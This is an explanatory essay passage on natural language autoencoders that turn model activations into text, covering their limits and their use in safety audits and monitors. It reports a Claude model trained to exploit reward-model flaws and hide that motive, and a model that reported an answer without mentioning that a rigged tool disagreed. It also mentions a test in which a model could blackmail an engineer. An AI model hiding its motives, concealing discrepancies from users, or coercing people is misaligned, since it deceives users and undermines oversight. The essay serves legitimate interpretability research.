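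A description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related method by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A feature label such as "plural nouns" can be accurate, but if several features share it, it doesn't identify any one of them.

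### What the verbalizer already knows

Describing activations one at a time removes the ecological fallacy in the strict sense, because there is no group label to apply to an atypical member. In the rare cases when the Colorado neuron fires on tornadoes, the description can mention tornadoes. But the verbalizer learned from many activations, so it may describe an activation by what is usually true of similar ones.

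The loss gives it little reason not to when two situations look alike inside the model. Suppose that activations for firework displays and for instructions on making explosives have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95. If the verbalizer describes both as fireworks, and the reconstructor returns the fireworks activation, the squared error on an explosives text is

$$2 - 2\times 0.95 = 0.1$$

If there is one such text for every 1,000 about fireworks, the mistake raises the average error by only about 0.0001. Training could therefore leave the wrong description in place, even though it describes a single activation rather than a feature.

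Lek and colleagues prove a more general limit. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description is $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations that receive that description. The error therefore depends on a group average, even though the method is meant to describe individual activations. If four equally common activations point north, south, east and west, the description "east or west" rules out half of them, but the mean of the remaining two is zero, as it was for all four. The lowest possible error stays at 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the extra information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to recover an activation from a noisy copy plus the description, which can reward such information. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported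 claims.

The verbalizer may also add information that isn't in the activation. Anthropic reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide this motive. Auditing agents with an NLA uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools and no access to the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the flaws from invented documents. When a description mentioned "known reward model biases", the information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training.

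An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use a description whether its information came from the activation or from what the verbalizer itself had learned, but the second source confounds claims about what one activation represented. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by applying verbalizers for four original models to versions of those models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The verbalizers had not learned the secret words, but they named the right one at 14% to 27% of token positions. They could not have copied it from the text, although they might have guessed it from the hints.

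### From single descriptions to general claims

During the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The description of the activation at that answer referred to deception, and someone who read it alone might have concluded that the model had planned to deceive the user. The descriptions at earlier tokens did not mention deception, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported the rest of their account, in which the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer.

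A plan is a pattern across tokens, so drawing a conclusion about the whole response from that one token would be an individualistic fallacy. The wrong-language answers raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they came from a mismatch between prompts and responses in the training data, which no single activation could have revealed. The researchers formed a hypothesis from the descriptions, but they had to compare transcripts and search the data to confirm it.

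A description can include some context. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of their test models. Such a description covers what fine-tuning changed, but still only for one case at a time.

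A general claim about the model requires summarizing many descriptions, which brings back earlier problems. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer impractical to describe in full. Researchers must therefore choose which activations to describe. If signs of awareness appear at 20 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 78% of the time. Something like this probably happened in a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer. The NLA measure found less awareness there than the model expressed in writing, partly because the written suspicions took up a small part of long responses. Even tokens right next to those suspicions had descriptions with no sign of awareness.

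The rule for combining descriptions matters as much as the sample. The 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified counts a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions shows awareness. The share of descriptions that show awareness could be anywhere from 0.52% (one in each flagged transcript) to 26% (all 50 in each). A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts if its errors were independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise against reading the result as the share of time the model believes it is in a test.

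They suggest that language models could search, cluster and summarize descriptions at scale. A model used this way would work much like an explainer, with the same risk of leaving out exceptions. The advantage over a feature label is that researchers can choose groups that suit their question and go back to the separate descriptions behind each summary. As with labels, researchers could also use strata and independent coders, though a second coder who reads only the descriptions can't catch an error that the verbalizer made in all of them.

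### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving manageable. One practical reason for urgency, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its output may miss more.

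Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This caution is sensible because the descriptions often contain unsupported claims. A monitor can still be useful if it flags bad behavior more often than ordinary traffic and someone investigates what it flags.
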